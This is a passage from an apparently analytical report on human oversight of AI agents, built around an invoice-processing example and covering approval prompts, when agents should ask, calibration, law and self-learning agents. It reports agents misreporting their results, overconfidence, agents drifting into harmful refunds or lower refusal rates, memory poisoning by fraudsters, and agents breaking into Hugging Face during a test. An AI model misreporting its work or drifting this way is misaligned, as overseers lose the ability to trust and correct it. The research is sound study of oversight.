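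The number of pull requests with no human reviewer rose more sharply than the percentage did, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, about 11 had no human reviewer. By the end, each 100 had grown to 310, and about 99 of those had no human reviewer, nine times as many as before.

This caused no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain later. Much of the earlier human review may have found little, or the AI reviewers may have caught most of what people used to catch, but the data don't show which.

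It is also unclear how much of the extra output came from AI. Developers chose when to start using the tools, and the researchers' more cautious estimate is that adopting and using them raised a developer's output by 46% rather than 109%. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and wanted the project to succeed, so other companies may gain less.

Other companies report the same bottleneck. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the software vendor Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more pull requests but took 91% longer to review them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute over how to respond. Some people regard human review as the obstacle to faster development, and the company StrongDM forbids people to review its agents' code. Others want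 a person to remain accountable for every change.

This choice would be harder for an invoice office, because it has fewer automatic tests than programmers do and may not be able to reverse a bad payment.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct evidence is for better prompts. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four designs and had each person judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

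| What the reviewer sees | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

In the auditor example, the last design shows the reviewer the user's instruction and, below it, that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer draws the conclusion. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it added a further 8 percentage points, but with so few people the true effect could range from a 20-point improvement to a slight worsening. Neither design with the full information did well when the violation depended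 on several linked steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

These prompts take about twice as long to answer as the plain one, so office staff could answer fewer of them in the same time. They also depend on software to work out the combined effect correctly. The researchers' own monitor detected 89% of the violations in a separate test, and the reviewer would see no warning about the rest.

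A clearer display can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied how people look for errors in the records of computer-use agents. Hossain and colleagues cite its finding that one design helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

Another remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a tiring reviewer to argue that sending her every action can be less safe than sending her only some. The figures from Anthropic's testers illustrate how this could happen. Suppose 500 actions include 12 dangerous ones, spread evenly, and a reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 she sees and 5% after that. If she reviews all 500, she stops fewer than one dangerous action on average. If a filter sends her only 50 actions, including 10 of the 12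 dangerous ones, she stops 1.7 on average, even though the filter misses the other two.

The benefit of showing people fewer approval prompts depends on their reviewing the remaining ones more carefully, and there was no sign of this in Yan's experiment. The model removed 8 of the 18 prompts, all for necessary actions, yet participants blocked slightly fewer of the excessive actions than the group that saw every prompt. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment was a poor test of whether removing prompts helps.

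Mitchell and colleagues list many more measures. A company can plant known errors in an agent's work, as Hsu and colleagues also suggest, and give a break or more training to reviewers who miss them. It can rotate people between tasks, limit the length of review sessions, and have reviewers do some of the work by hand so that they don't forget how. It can ask a reviewer to write down her own answer before she sees the agent's. In the invoice workflow, a clerk might have to type the total from the supplier's PDF before the screen shows the agent's figure.

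Mitchell and colleagues support these ideas with research on other kinds of automation but do not test them on people who supervise agents. The tester study measured attention with a planted error but did not examine whether people become more careful once they know some errors are planted. Having the clerk type the total first would make it hard to approve an invoice unread, but it would also give the clerk back some of the data entry that the agent was supposed to take over.

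Some of these measures may be unpopular. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI. They also point out that recording how long each approval takes is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the records to judge staff. A clerk who knows that the company times her approvals can wait ten seconds before clicking "yes" without reading any more of the invoice.

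## When an agent should stop and ask a person

Each question an agent asks takes a person's time, and people who answer too many stop reading them closely. An agent should therefore ask only when the answer is likely to be worth the person's time and attention.

Suppose an invoice agent is about to make a payment. Let p be the chance that the payment is wrong, L the loss if it is, r the chance that a reviewer corrects the error, and c the cost of the review. If the agent pays without asking, the company loses p × L on average. If the agent asks, the company spends c on the review and still loses p × (1 − r) × L on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. Asking is cheaper when

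c + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L, which simplifies to p × r × L > c.

An agent should ask a person when the chance of error, times the chance that the person corrects it, times the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of asking. If a review costs $5 (ten minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour) and corrects 90% of errors, asking about a payment that would lose $10,000 if wrong is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 0.06% (5 ÷ (0.9 × 10,000)), or about 1 in 1,800. For an entry that someone could reverse for $20 if wrong, the chance of error must be above 28% (5 ÷ (0.9 × 20)).

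### How much the reviewer corrects

The 90% figure is optimistic, because in the experiments on approval prompts, people shown a plain prompt stopped 45% of the bad actions, and paid testers stopped 14%.

| Errors the reviewer corrects | Ask about a $10,000 error above | Ask about a $20 error above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.06% | 28% |
| 45% | 0.11% | 56% |
| 14% | 0.36% | never |

With the plain prompt, those reviewers spent a median of 16 seconds on each decision rather than ten minutes, which costs about 13 cents at the same wage. For a $20 error, this quick prompt is worth using when the chance of error is above 1.5%, and it is a better choice than the careful $5 review until that chance reaches about 54%. For a $10,000 error, the careful review is better from about 0.11% upwards. It makes sense to use quick prompts for small mistakes and save careful reviews for expensive ones.

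Reviewers can also block correct work. People refused 8% of the harmless requests shown with the plain prompt. If the careful reviewer does so just as often and each needless refusal costs $10 to sort out, the threshold for the $20 error rises from 28% to 31%.

A reviewer who sees only the agent's own report may have little chance of finding an error. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine models on browser tasks, with a language model playing the users. The simulated users reviewed 800 failed attempts at tasks such as sending an email or booking a stay, and at first judged 56% of them complete. After seeing what had changed on the website, they judged only 27% complete. A human reviewer might be more suspicious, but would also need to see a record of what changed.

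### Whether an agent knows when it is wrong

To apply the rule, an agent needs a good estimate of its chance of error. It is well calibrated if its estimates match the results. For example, about 90% of the invoices it rates 90% likely to be correct should be correct.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 programming tasks to test how well agents judge finished code. After an agent finished a task, a second agent built on the same model examined the code and estimated the chance that it was right. The second agent could read files but not run tests.

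| Model | Average estimated success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

An estimate of 73% success implies a 27% chance of error. That is just below the 28% threshold for asking about the $20 mistake, so the agent wouldn't ask, even though the real chance of error was 65%.

A company can correct this kind of overconfidence by comparing past estimates with past results and lowering new estimates to match. But the estimates also have to be lower for bad work than for good work, or they won't help anyone choose which tasks to check. If GPT-5.2 Codex estimated a 35% chance of success for every task, it would be right on average, but its estimates would be useless for making that choice. Given one success and one failure, the reviewing agents rated the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with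 50% for guessing.

Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. In 97% of tasks, Claude's confidence fell during the run, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A company that had Claude call a person whenever its confidence dropped would interrupt successful runs as well as failing ones.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before it estimated the chance that the work was correct helped. The share of failures it rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%, while the cost of each review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered estimates equally for good and bad work, so a statistical correction would have worked better. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad work, but with only 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

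These models are about a year old. Li and colleagues included newer ones, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In runs where a model scored worse than it had on the original instructions, the agent's final report did not match the actual result in 45% of information tasks and 26% of action tasks. This suggests that newer agents still often fail to recognise or report their mistakes, although it is not a measurement of calibration.

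For very expensive errors, even good calibration may not be enough. Before starting a task, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, and the implied 1% chance of error is 18 times the threshold for a $10,000 payment. A company would need about 5,400 consecutive correct payments that the agent had rated as safe to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.06% of such payments are wrong. Until then, it should send every $10,000 payment to a person, however confident the agent is.

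### Training an agent to hand over cases

Developers can also train an agent to recognise which cases it should leave to a person, which researchers call learned deferral. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) addresses part of this problem. Working at the business software company SAP, Hathidara trained a small language model to output, at every step, its confidence that the whole task would succeed. The training reward for this was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is now the model's confidence and Y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed.

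Under this formula, the model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. Suppose that chance is 70%. If the model states 70%, its average reward is 0.79. If it states 100%, it gets 1 when the task succeeds and 0 when it fails, for an average of 0.70.

In a text-based game of household tasks, training reduced the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success from 42 percentage points to below 12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. In a separate experiment on recorded runs in three environments, the steps where the trained model was most confident were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to come from a successful run.

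In two of the three environments, the step number and the length of the model's output predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence did, which explains part of that result. After Hathidara removed the effect of both, the trained confidence still predicted success to some extent. The trained agent was much better at recognising from the start which tasks it would fail than at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. An invoice agent with the same abilities could pass handwritten invoices to a clerk but would probably not notice that it had mistyped one amount.

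Hathidara's agent never handed anything to a real person. A complete system would also have to learn how accurate the person is on each kind of case. If the agent gets 80% of handwritten invoices right and the clerk gets 99%, it makes sense to hand them over. But the agent should keep long, repetitive price lists if it gets 90% of them right and a tired clerk gets 85%, even though it is far from certain.

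### What belongs in the loss and the cost

The loss depends on how much of the damage someone can undo. If banks return 80% of mistaken payments and each recovery takes $50 of work, the average loss on a wrong $10,000 payment is about $2,050, and the threshold for asking rises from 0.06% to 0.27%. Mistakes also tend to become harder to undo over time. A clerk can delete a draft entry in seconds but may never recover the money after the payment run, so the best time to ask is often just before the run.

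Delay adds to the cost of asking. Suppose a supplier gives a 2% discount on a $10,000 invoice if the company pays today, but the clerk won't answer until tomorrow. Losing the $200 discount raises the cost of asking to $205 and the threshold to 2.3%. The agent can process other invoices while it waits, but the discount is still lost. In some work, waiting is the greater danger, for example when an agent finds an intruder in the company's computers and needs permission to disconnect a machine.

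One answer can also settle many cases. If there is a 10% chance that an agent has misunderstood a supplier's discount terms, and each error costs $20, asking about one invoice saves $1.80 on average (0.1 × 0.9 × 20). If the same terms apply to 200 invoices, asking once saves an average of $360.

Much of the harm may fall on people outside the workflow. If the agent wrongly rejects a small supplier's invoice, the company may spend $20 fixing the error, while the supplier waits weeks for the money and can't pay its staff. A company that counts only its own loss would set the threshold at 28%. If it also counted a $2,000 loss to the supplier, the threshold would be about 0.3%. Some harms are hard to price, such as a patient's delayed treatment or an employee's unfair dismissal.

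An average can also hide the danger of a single very large loss. A small company that could not survive a $1 million mistake may sensibly review payments of that size even when the review costs slightly more, on average, than it saves.

### Questions that change the decision

An agent may also need to ask because it lacks a fact. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the agent weigh how much it expects the answer to improve its result against the effort the question demands of the user. Suppose an invoice has a 60% chance of falling under contract A and a 40% chance of falling under contract B, and paying under the wrong one costs $100. Without asking, the agent would choose A and lose $40 on average. If the clerk knows the answer and the effort of giving it costs $5, asking saves $35 on average.

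Now suppose that both contracts set the same price. The agent is just as unsure which one applies, but the answer wouldn't change the payment, so it has no reason to ask. Under a rule to ask whenever confidence falls below 80%, the agent would ask in both cases. Dong and colleagues tested their method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, and report that it matched or beat the best alternatives they had tuned by hand.

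*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a benchmark built on the same idea. Each task is an optimisation problem, so ordinary software can calculate exactly how much each hidden fact could change the best plan. The benchmark also includes facts that don't change the plan, to test whether an agent asks unnecessary questions. An office can't calculate the value of a question so precisely, but it can give an agent examples of facts that do and don't affect a payment.

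This comparison depends on both cost and uncertainty, and *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) argues that agents need calibrated estimates to weigh them well. An agent that wrongly gives contract A a 99% chance would expect a question to save only $1, so it would not ask.

Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* distinguishes information an agent can find by research from preferences only the user can settle. An invoice agent can look up a missing contract number, but it cannot find out by research whether the manager would rather pay early for a discount or keep the cash until the due date. Anthropic says teaching its models to tell these apart is an unsolved challenge.

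### What agents ask about

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Claude classified the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
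| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Anthropic takes the increase in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the figures. The increase may also occur because complex tasks have more steps. If a complex task has ten times as many steps as a simple one and leads to twice as many questions, Claude asks only a fifth as many questions per step. Some stops also have little to do with uncertainty, since an agent without a password it needs can't continue however sure it is of the plan.

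Researchers have to know what information is missing to judge an agent's questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents on precision, the share of their questions that are relevant, and recall, the share of the gaps that their questions address. Suppose an invoice task has four gaps, and an agent asks ten questions, three of which each address a different gap. Its precision is 30% and its recall is 75%. The benchmark's combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 43%, so that an agent can't do well by asking about everything. No model scored consistently high on both precision and recall.

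This score weights precision and recall equally, but the rule for when to ask doesn't. When a needless question costs $5 and a missed one can cost $10,000, a company should prefer an agent that asks too much. When a missed question costs $20, it should usually prefer one that asks too little.

In Li and colleagues' study, simulated users described 74 tasks in their own words, sometimes leaving out requirements. The agents could ask up to five questions per run. Across all the runs, the nine models asked 609 questions, or about one for every five or six runs. Only 24% of the questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out, though some of the others may have been useful for confirming something important.

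Missing information also explains only part of why the agents did worse with users' own versions of the instructions. They met 69% of the requirements on average with the original instructions and 44% with the users' versions. In 60% of the cases where the score fell, the agent worked on what the user asked for but got something wrong. All the lost points came from requirements the user never mentioned in only 17% of these cases.

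When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the users' versions fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. On action tasks with complete instructions, its score fell from 58% to 47% because the simulated user answered the needless question with extra conditions that were not in the original task. A real user might answer differently, but an unnecessary question can make the result worse as well as delay it.

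Benchmarks can also score agents lower for stopping when they should. In 11% of the cases where the score fell, the user had asked for a draft or a review before the final step, and the agent correctly stopped there, but the automatic checker counted the task as failed. Training an agent to maximise such scores would teach it to ignore the user's request to stop.

### When a question comes too late

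In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value as a run goes on. They removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at a set point during the run, whether or not the agent had asked. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on a tool-use benchmark. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know what to produce, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use.

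| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An early answer about the goal helped almost as much as complete instructions, but an answer given 30% of the way through the run had lost most of that benefit. Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway. Their figures suggest a faster decline, since such an answer at 30% raised success only from 33% to 36%. Some results are based on as few as five combinations of model and task.

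A late answer can still help an agent. On software repairs with a missing rule, agents that learned the rule after 90% of the run succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned it. These results contradict the paper's own claim that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none. An invoice agent that learns late that payments over $5,000 need a second signature can still hold the payment, but most of its work is wasted if it learns late that the manager wanted to dispute the invoice rather than pay it.

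In 300 sessions on simulated office tasks, models that decided for themselves when to ask a person did so late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but an office can avoid much of the problem by having the agent confirm the goal before it starts.

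Developers can also build the stops into the software. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a written specification that lists an application's agents, tools and data sources, and the points where work must pause for a person. Separate software enforces these pauses, so they work even if the agent is overconfident, but someone has to foresee the need for each one.

### How much autonomy to allow

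Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face argued in a 2025 paper that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, by which they meant agents that can write and run their own code without preset limits. Their main reason is that the risk to people grows as users give up more control.

The asking rule partly supports Mitchell and colleagues, because it requires an estimate of the loss, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong with an agent that can run any code. But risk also depends on what the agent can reach, and such an agent may do little harm on a sealed computer with no real data. This is the best objection to a general ban, although it depends on the computer staying sealed. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing a test at the time.

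Anthropic argues that people needn't approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters. It says that requiring approval for every action would slow the work without necessarily making it safer, and the low refusal rates in the approval experiments support this. It also argues that it is too early for governments to require particular forms of oversight.

It is hard to know when an agent needs to stop and ask a person. An overconfident agent won't flag that it might be wrong, and a person watching it may not notice a wrong amount before the payment goes out. A company using agents may also bear only part of the loss from a mistake, which gives it less reason to protect a supplier who doesn't get paid.

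The 2026 Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profits in 13 countries. Its companion report on agents recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Depending on the case, a person might approve an action beforehand, watch the agent work, review a batch of results or rely partly on another AI system. The report also favours relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

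A framework from Singapore's media and technology regulator lists four reasons to require human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. Following this framework, an invoice office could require approval for large payments, changes to a supplier's bank details, and invoices far above the supplier's usual amount, while letting the agent enter routine invoices alone.

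This is close to the asking rule, but without numbers, so two companies could both claim to follow it even if one reviews payments above $500 and the other only those above $500,000. A more serious objection is that a sequence of actions may be risky even when each action seems safe on its own. In the earlier example of the file sent to an auditor, each step looked harmless, so a system that graded actions one by one might never have called a person.

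### What the law requires

Some decisions need a person even when a calculation favours letting the agent act alone. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that companies use to choose job applicants, dismiss employees or assess individuals' credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on them, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, although it requires two people to confirm the result in certain uses of remote biometric identification.

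These duties do not apply yet because the EU has postponed its high-risk requirements, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that only processes invoices between companies would usually not count as high-risk.

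Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Safeguards generally still apply to these decisions, and where the exception is a contract or consent, they include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

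Human approval alone doesn't satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. European data protection authorities have advised that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. If the reviewer approves everything unread, the decision may still be "solely automated" in law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article to clarify when companies may use automated decisions for contracts.

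In 2025, California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. The state then passed a law on dismissal decisions in 2026. Regulations under California's privacy act also took effect in January 2026 and cover automated decisions on hiring and dismissal. Businesses that already use such systems have until January 2027 to comply. Under these regulations, a decision has human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

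An employer that counts only its own costs could easily conclude that an agent's dismissal decisions don't need review. If one decision in 1,000 were wrong and each mistake cost the employer $5,000, a $5 review that corrected 90% of the mistakes would save an average of $4.50 per decision. Under the asking rule, the employer would then skip the review, because the calculation leaves out the harm to the person who loses the job.

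## Agents that learn from their environment

Agents that learn from their environment could remove much of the human work that remains in a workflow. For example, if a clerk tells an invoice agent which contract a supplier uses, the agent can store the answer and apply it to the supplier's next invoice, so the clerk doesn't have to answer the same question again. But this learning also changes the agent after people have tested it, which makes earlier test results less reliable for predicting what it will do.

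### Four things that can change

| What changes | What triggers the change | What the agent stores | How it affects later work | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in memory | A correction, or a fact found during a run | "This supplier's invoices fall under contract 17" | Software adds relevant notes to the prompt | Anyone with access to the memory |
| Procedures | A run that seems to have succeeded or failed | The steps for finding a contract, with the supplier's name left blank | The agent follows them as guidance or calls them as a tool | Anyone with access, though judging them takes knowledge of the application |
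| Prompts and tools | A review of recent runs, often by a model | A rewritten instruction or a new piece of code | A new instruction can affect every run, and new code affects the runs that call it | Someone who compares versions, usually a developer |
| Model weights | Further training, sometimes on the agent's own attempts | Changes to the numbers that make up the model | They can affect every response | Nobody can read them, so people have to test the agent's behaviour |

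*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly improve agents by changing what surrounds the model, such as notes, procedures and prompts, instead of its weights. These are text or code, so a person can read them, delete one or restore an earlier version. That only helps if somebody reviews them, and few offices would have time to read 2,000 notes. Production teams tend to prefer off-the-shelf models, so a change in the weights usually reaches an office as a new model version.

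### Learning procedures from past runs

Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) is an early method for learning procedures, which Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, tested with GPT-4 on the WebArena benchmark. The agent begins with only a description of basic actions such as clicking and typing. It then repeats four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task, using whatever is in its memory.
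2. A language model judges from the record of the run whether the attempt succeeded. It doesn't have the correct answer.
3. If the verdict is success, a model extracts the parts of the run that could be useful in other tasks. It replaces details such as "dry cat food" with a placeholder such as "{product-name}".
4. The software adds these workflows to the memory, and the agent starts the next task.

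In symbols, if Mₜ is the memory before task t, eₜ is the record of the run and I is the extraction step, then

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + I(eₜ) if the judge accepts the run, and Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ if it doesn't.

Each workflow has a short description and a series of steps. Each step records the state of the page, the agent's reasoning and the action it took. Workflows can build on one another. On a map website, the agent first learned to find a place by name. When a later task required a zip code, the agent reused those steps, added a few more and stored the result as a new workflow. An invoice agent might similarly learn to find a contract by the supplier's name, then reuse those steps to process invoices that lack a contract number.

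An agent using Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) completed 35.5% of the WebArena tasks. The best published agent without human-written help for these websites had completed 23.5%, but it also received the full code of each page. Given only the simplified version that AWM used, it completed 15.0%. AWM also needed about two fewer steps per task.

SteP is a more useful comparison for human work because it used 14 workflows that human experts wrote for this benchmark. It completed 33.0% of tasks, slightly less than the agent that wrote its own workflows. The learned workflows made up for the lack of expert-written ones, but this doesn't prove they were better, because the two agents also differed in other ways.

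WebArena creates many of its tasks from shared templates, so the agent might have been repeating solutions from tasks with the same template. Wang and colleagues checked this by running it on one task from each template. It still completed 33.2% of these tasks, compared with 20.5% for the agent without learned workflows. On the map website, most of the improvement came within the first 40 tasks.

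AWM can also extract its workflows before deployment, from recorded runs that people know to be correct. The workflows then stay fixed, so someone could review them all before the agent starts work. On Mind2Web, another benchmark of web tasks, the fixed version chose the right action in 45.1% of steps on familiar types of task, compared with 43.6% for the version that learned as it went. In unfamiliar domains, the fixed version did worse, at 32.6% against 35.5%. Neither was close to working alone, since even the better version completed only 4.8% of whole tasks on the familiar sites.

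Wang and colleagues also tried turning workflows into tools that run a fixed series of clicks, but GPT-4 called these in only 18.5% of tasks. The tools could fail much as an RPA bot does. For example, a workflow for booking a flight entered the city and continued without choosing from the list of nearby airports that the website had opened.

### Results on long streams of tasks

AWM learns only from successful runs. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that it therefore cannot store lessons from failures, or from runs that went wrong and recovered. The method in *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores short pieces of advice from both successes and failures. Before each task, it retrieves the advice from the most similar earlier tasks. The paper compares this method with AWM on newer models, using WebArena without its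 map tasks.

| Model | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

With newer models, AWM's large gain shrank to a few points at most, and Claude did slightly worse with AWM than without it. These models may already have been able to do much of what GPT-4 had to learn, such as searching for a product in an online shop.

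ReasoningBank did less well when other researchers tested it. In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested five learning methods on a stream of 300 tasks from six benchmarks, ranging from customer service to software repair. The agents had to judge their own work. ReasoningBank raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score by 2.8 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 1.4, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.1. ReasoningBank's developers had measured gains of 4.6 to 8.3 points, though on different tasks and models.

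Across all five methods, learning added 0.75 to 1.37 points on average, depending on how the researchers mixed the tasks. Of 135 runs, 90 beat the same model without learning and 44 did worse. GPT-5.4 had the lowest score without learning and got slightly worse on average with it. Yan and colleagues think its memory filled up with failed attempts. That is plausible, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

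The order of the tasks also seems to matter. GPT-5.4 with one of the memory methods attempted the same 50 customer-service tasks in three runs, each in a different order. It completed an average of 50% of them, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. Two offices that installed the same agent could therefore see very different performance only because their invoices arrived in a different order.

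Most of these streams consist of separate tasks in sequence. The benchmark *Evo-Memory* (2025), for example, combined science questions, mathematics, programming and text-based games. In an office, later work often depends on earlier work, and *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) designed its streams to reflect this. Some of its tasks test whether an agent applies facts and rules it received earlier. Others, practical tasks such as programming and data analysis, test whether the agent improves with practice.

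Chen and colleagues ran each agent under three conditions. In the first, the agent started every task afresh. In the second, it kept its files and history. In the third, it kept them and could also update its memory, procedures or prompts after each task. The table shows the average score out of 100 for each condition, across five agent programs running on GPT-6.1 Terra.

| Type of task | Fresh start | Files and history kept | Updates also allowed |
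|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and rules | 61.5 | 76.5 | 80.9 |
| Practical tasks | 49.7 | 51.8 | 53.8 |

Most of the gain on facts and rules came from keeping the files and history. Updates added a further gain on average, but their effect ranged from 23 points better for one program to 3 points worse for two others.

Even the larger differences may have nothing to do with learning. On another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the program Hermes scored 14 points higher on practical tasks when allowed to make updates, but the records contain no change to its saved memory and procedures. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat their runs, and they caution that the results are descriptive. Showing that a stored lesson helps would require running the same later tasks with and without it.

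### A correction that becomes a rule

Suppose the invoice agent matches a supplier's invoice to contract A, and a clerk changes it to contract B. The supplier sends four invoices a month, and each correction takes three minutes. The clerk spends 144 minutes a year making the same correction if the agent doesn't save it, but only three minutes if it does.

Suppose a clerk corrects an invoice to use contract B, which applies only because the invoice is for a special order. The agent stores the rule "use contract B for this supplier" and gets the next 47 invoices wrong, although the clerk meant to fix only one. Somebody now has the new job of finding out what the agent has learned and whether it is right.

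Chen and colleagues included this problem in their benchmark. An agent receives a rule, applies it, and later receives a correction to part of it. Some streams also contain a temporary exception that the agent must not treat as permanent. The agent typically has to recall the rule after 19 other tasks. The main scores combine these tests with ordinary office tasks, so they don't show how often agents retained a correction or wrongly made an exception permanent.

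An agent that judges its own work can store an error even when no clerk is involved. If AWM's judge were as accurate as GPT-4 was in the ECLAIR tests, about one in ten of the runs it learned from would be failures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect workflows can make the agent perform worse, but they don't measure how many it stored.

A stored error is easier to find than a random one because it keeps happening. If a clerk checks 5% of invoices at random and notices every error, she will find the wrong rule after about 20 affected invoices on average. She can then look up the others and correct them together. But at four affected invoices a month, finding the rule takes about five months. She also has to check each invoice against the contracts, because the agent's notes contain the same mistake.

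### Drift and loss of safety

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate feedback. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent that starts offering refunds to customers who haven't asked for them, because its memory shows that customers who received refunds left good ratings. An invoice agent could similarly learn that managers are happiest when it raises no queries, and stop querying doubtful charges.

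Shao and colleagues tested whether agents repeat actions that earned good ratings in the past even when those actions harm the user or the company. In 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each agent received a record of past actions and ratings, followed by a new request. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the harmful actions in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote the records for the main test by hand, so the result shows that a misleading memory can lead an agent to cause harm, but not how often such a memory would form in practice.

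Learning can also weaken an agent's refusal to do harmful things. In another experiment, a coding agent built on a large Qwen model learned strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The repairs were unrelated to harmful code, but the strategies may have encouraged the agent to complete whatever task it received.

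*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar decline in safety in agents that operated in a simulated household. Their memories held only experience from harmless tasks, yet they soon carried out harmful instructions more often. None of the models returned to its original level of safety. Safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps, so running an agent longer doesn't seem to restore it.

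Agents that extend their own tools can also create security risks. Shao and colleagues found that agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases. When the agents looked for tools online, they failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time.

Training on self-generated tasks reduced safety in all the models that Shao and colleagues tested. One computer-use agent stopped avoiding phishing websites after this training. Someone can delete a bad note, but undoing this training requires restoring the old weights. All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may hold up better.

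Outsiders can also exploit an agent's memory. Calvanese and colleagues warn that attackers could "poison" it so that the agent adopts unsafe habits. For example, a fraudster might email an invoice agent that a supplier has changed its bank details. If the agent stores the new details, the fraudster receives every later payment to that supplier, not just one.

### How many clean cases justify removing a reviewer

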